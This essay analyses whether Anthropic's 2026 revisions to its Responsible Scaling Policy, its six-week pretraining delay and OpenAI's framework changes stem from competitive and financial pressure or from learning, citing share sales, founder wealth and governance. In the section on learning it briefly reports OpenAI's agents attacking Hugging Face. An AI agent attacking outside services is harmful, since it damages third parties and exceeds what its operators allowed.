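The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful firms would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited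 the lack of effective regulation.

The argument depends on marginal risk, the danger one firm adds to what its rivals already cause. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if two leading firms are both careless, 8% if only one is careful and 2% if both are. A firm that becomes careful alone reduces the risk by only two percentage points, and may lose customers and influence. But if both firms stay careless for this reason, the risk stays at 10%.

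Anthropic tried to limit this problem by promising to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise for the case that prompted the change, in which rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if marginal risk is a major part of the argument for it.

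Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized Anthropic for abandoning commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, replied that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argued that honesty about constraints is better than promises a firm won't keep, but that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

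The change was also less sudden than it looked. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI attached conditions to its own clause about rivals, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. The Decoder notes that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That now seems too harsh, since the framework's Critical threshold helped slow the Astra model in 2026.

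Three firms, two led by researchers and one by someone from start-ups and investing, made similar allowances for their rivals. This is better evidence that competition influenced them than the dates of funding rounds are. It doesn't show that the firms were wrong to make these allowances, because a pause by one firm may achieve little.

### What the leaders stand to gain

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised about $79 billion for the company and $2 billion for existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Its filing showed that each of the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at that price. CEO Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025 was about $18 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). A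 1% change in the share price would therefore change his wealth by about $200 million, or 11 times that year's pay.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Even a founder who keeps the pledge has a reason to want a high share price, because it means more money for the causes they support. Employees also gain from a high share price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the average employee's wealth after the sale at more than $40 million, so employees who might raise a warning also have a lot to lose from a delay.

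The company itself needs to keep growing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the leases equal more than six years of revenue.

Anthropic's shareholders have less power over Amodei than most shareholders have over a chief executive. The founders own roughly 9% of the shares but control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Amodei is therefore more likely to face pressure from competitors, and from the need to pay for computing power, than from a shareholder vote.

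Personal wealth can't fully explain the clauses about rivals. OpenAI adopted one, although Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in the company, and he received none when it restructured in October 2025.

### A delay after the share sale

Early in 2026, Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that it would not pace its development by itself. But on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"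 in a race where American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had taken other costly steps. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that the company had held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

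This delay is the best evidence against a simple version of the prediction about money and competition. It came when Amodei's stake had never been worth more and rivals were close. But Anthropic had just raised a lot of money, which made a delay easier to afford, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. At the offer price, a 7% rise would add about $1.4 billion to each founder's stake. Investors may have had other reasons to buy that morning, but there is no sign that the delay hurt the share price.

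Anthropic was also under pressure to be more careful. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading. Voters had just given Democrats a majority in the House of Representatives, and the party's leader there had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Pressure can therefore make a firm safer, so a prediction that it will "move decisions" is too vague unless it gives the direction.

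One of Amodei's proposals gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. He wants the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own, about a fifth of that. Some of the difference may reflect caution about an untested rule, but the rest is plausibly time Anthropic thinks it can't give up unless its rivals wait too.

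### Learning or pressure?

A defender of expert leaders could reply that these leaders change their policies because they learn more. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports Amodei's own account of such a change. He considered a 2023 call for a pause premature because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both developments are specific and bear directly on the danger, so his account is believable.

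Some revisions of Anthropic's policy also look like learning. In 2024 it began to require full evaluations every six months instead of every three, because the shorter schedule had left teams too little time to improve their tests. The new rule looks looser but can produce better evidence. The February 2026 revision is different because the lessons Anthropic cited were mainly about competitors and governments, and a leader wouldn't need technical training to learn them.

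The timing of revisions could help separate the two explanations. Revisions driven by learning should follow new results, while those driven by pressure should come just before a rule becomes burdensome. The May 2025 exemption came eight days before the first release it affected, but this timing is weak evidence of pressure because Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. If it has three major releases a year and the dates are unrelated, each revision has a 24 in 365 chance of landing in the eight days before a release, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (341/365)⁸, or about 42%. The stronger reason to suspect pressure is that the exemption loosened the standard that was about to apply to the new model.

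New evidence should sometimes make rules stricter and sometimes looser. Anthropic's 2026 revisions did both, but the largest loosening concerned the promise to pause, which could have burdened the company most, while the clearest tightening concerned outside review and disclosure, which were less of a burden. Pressure explains that pattern somewhat better than new evidence does, though it doesn't explain the November delay.

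Decisions that leaders commit to in advance would provide better evidence. A firm could write down which test results would make it relax a rule, then publish the results when it relaxes the rule. It could also show the same evidence to outside experts with no shares in the company, ask whether they would make the change, and record their answers before telling them what its leaders had decided. Learning would be the better explanation if the outsiders usually agreed with the leaders, and pressure would be the better explanation if only people with a stake in the company found the evidence convincing.

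A change in competition would provide another test. If Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of its rivals, it would be likely to restore the promise once they accept similar limits. It would be unlikely to do so if it dropped the promise because it had learned that fixed promises are a poor way to manage risk, as Karnofsky argues. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the policy commits Anthropic to slowing down regardless of what its rivals do, that would count against the prediction about competition, particularly if Anthropic kept that commitment after falling behind.
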